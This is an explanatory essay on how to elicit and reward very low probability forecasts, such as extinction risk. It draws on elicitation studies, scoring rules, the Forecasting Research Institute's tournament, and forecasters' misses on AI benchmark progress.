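Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in 2100, but researchers can test whether people are more accurate in probabilities or in odds on questions that have known answers. Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards did this in *Conservatism in a Simple Probability Inference Task* (1966). Participants saw chips drawn from one of two bags and judged how likely it was to be each bag, and the researchers could calculate the right probability after each draw. Most people were too cautious, but those who answered in odds, including on a logarithmic scale, came closer to the right answer than those who answered in probabilities. Using odds made their answers more extreme, which corrected for their caution but would have made overconfident people less accurate.

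In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (2013), Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch compared several formats, again using events with known probabilities. Numerical answers followed the true probabilities more closely than rating scales or marks on a line. But the events had low to moderate probabilities, far above one in a million.

*A New Scale for Assessing Perceptions of Chance* (Woloshin and colleagues, 2000) presents a scale from 0 to 100%, with a drawing of a magnifying glass that enlarges the part below 1% and divides it logarithmically. This lets people mark chances such as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, but someone who doesn't know which to choose may just scatter their marks over a wider range. The scale would improve accuracy only if the marks also matched the real frequencies better.

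Asking for frequencies, such as the number of cases in 100, helps when people can picture the cases. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get several thousand conditional probabilities about cancer of the esophagus from medical specialists. The specialists had to imagine a hundred patients with a particular set of characteristics, which was very hard or even impossible because the disease is so rare in the Netherlands. Imagining a hundred versions of the next century is harder still. People who must answer with a whole number out of 100 also can't give a probability between 0 and 1%.

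The specialists had trouble with the other methods too. A line marked 0, 0.5 and 1 gave them little guidance, and because they marked several probabilities on the same line, they tended to space the marks attractively. Reference lotteries, in which a person compares a bet on the event with a draw from a box, took too long for so many questions. For a chance of 1 in 15 million, people would also have to imagine a box of 15 million balls, so they would face the same difficulty as before. The account doesn't compare the accuracy of the methods.

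### Comparing a risk with lightning

Reference events can improve an estimate when a person knows how two risks compare but not how large either is. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. He then told her that the chance for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The right figure is around 1 in 50,000, so her error shrank from at least 20-fold to 1.4-fold.

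The reference event raised her estimate, so such lists don't always push answers down. But this was one person answering one question. She also had useful knowledge about allergies, while nobody has similar knowledge about how the risk of extinction compares with the risk from lightning.

A single reference can also shift all of a person's answers without making them more sensitive to real differences. In the 1978 study of causes of death, giving people the number of deaths from electrocution instead of road accidents brought their average estimate for botulism closer to the truth but moved their average estimate for heart disease further from it. Several references spread across the scale might avoid this, though people could still pick whichever one sounds suitably small.

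Morris's 2023 plan for FRI's later research included asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a reference event such as a lightning strike, checking whether their tiny probabilities contradict each other, and testing forecasters in simulated worlds where the right answers are known. By September 2024, a team led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Some ways of asking produced more accurate low probabilities than others, but Karger didn't yet know whether the result would hold up. In late 2025, FRI still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work. It was also testing how wording affected answers from its panel of AI experts.

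A reader of the plan suggested asking for the order of magnitude first: between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on. Respondents wouldn't need to know anything about lightning. But someone who dislikes extreme answers could stop too early, and someone who chooses the last category could be off by any amount.

Another suggestion was to split extinction into stages by the share of people who die. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The superforecasters' medians of 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction imply that about one catastrophe in nine would lead to extinction, and the experts' medians imply nearly one in three. After a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, the population would still have to fall tenfold about six more times. A forecaster who gives each fall a 50% chance gets a 1.6% chance of all six. Multiplied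 by the 9% chance of catastrophe, that makes the extinction risk 0.14% instead of 1%.

Splitting the question into stages would probably lower the estimates, as the reader expected, but the lower figure could still be wrong. Silver multiplied six stages at 50% each to give Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which he went on to win. The stages of an extinction are also linked, since a disaster that has already killed 99% of people is much more likely than an ordinary one to kill 99.9%.

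### Rewards for small probabilities

Payment can encourage people to report what they believe, but how well it works for small probabilities depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 0.1% chance but reports 1%. Under the quadratic rule behind the Brier score, the exaggeration worsens the score by an average of 0.000081 points. If a perfect score earns $100 and the worst score earns nothing, the forecaster loses less than a cent on average.

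The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, the same exaggeration lowers the score by 0.0067 points, 83 times as much as under the quadratic rule. For someone who believes 50% and writes 51%, the logarithmic loss is only twice the quadratic loss. Logarithmic scoring therefore gives people a much stronger reason to be careful near 0% and 100%, although it can't give them knowledge they lack. Phillips and Edwards tried both rules. Paid participants learned more than unpaid ones, but most remained too cautious.

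Under the logarithmic rule, someone who gives 0% to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty, so the organizer has to cap the penalty or restrict the allowed answers. Either limit weakens the incentive to report extreme probabilities accurately, which is what makes the rule attractive.

Rewards can also cause compression. In *Lossed in translation*, Offerman and Palley study loss-averse people, who dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Under quadratic scoring, an answer near 0% or 100% risks a large loss, while an answer of 50% earns the same whatever happens. Their model predicts that loss-averse people with moderate beliefs may report exactly 50%, and that those with stronger beliefs will move their answers toward 50%.

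An ordinary reward does not work for extinction forecasts, because nobody can collect it if extinction happens. A forecaster who cares only about the money should write 0%, whatever they believe.

FRI therefore paid people to predict what other participants would say about the long-term questions. It had tested this on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. Those paid to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as those paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. But the method rewards agreement with the group, so if everyone expects the others to write 1% on a question about 2100, each has a reason to write 1% too.

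In the tournament, people who were good at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave 0.4%, and the worst fifth gave 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The best predictors may have understood the arguments better. The pattern may also arise because people often assume that others think as they do, which would lead someone who gave 32% to predict others' answers badly in a group with a median of 6%. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it.

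### Low probabilities for AI progress

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, so we can check the forecasts of people who were willing to give low probabilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. The forecasters did badly on AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

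| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' would imply 1 in 500. They weren't independent, since faster progress in language models made all of them more likely, so the results may amount to one large surprise rather than four. Even so, the superforecasters gave that surprise too low a probability, and a correction that moved their answers further from 50% would have made them worse. With AIA Forecaster's exponent of 1.73, the 2.3% for the Olympiad becomes 0.15%. This raises the Brier score only from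 0.955 to 0.997, but it raises the logarithmic penalty from 3.8 to 6.5.

Low probabilities did well on other questions. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's typical member beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Both groups also expected too much progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tons, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. People who doubted rapid change were wrong about AI but right about carbon capture, so these results don't justify moving every low forecast in the same direction.

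It also doesn't show whose extinction estimate to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.
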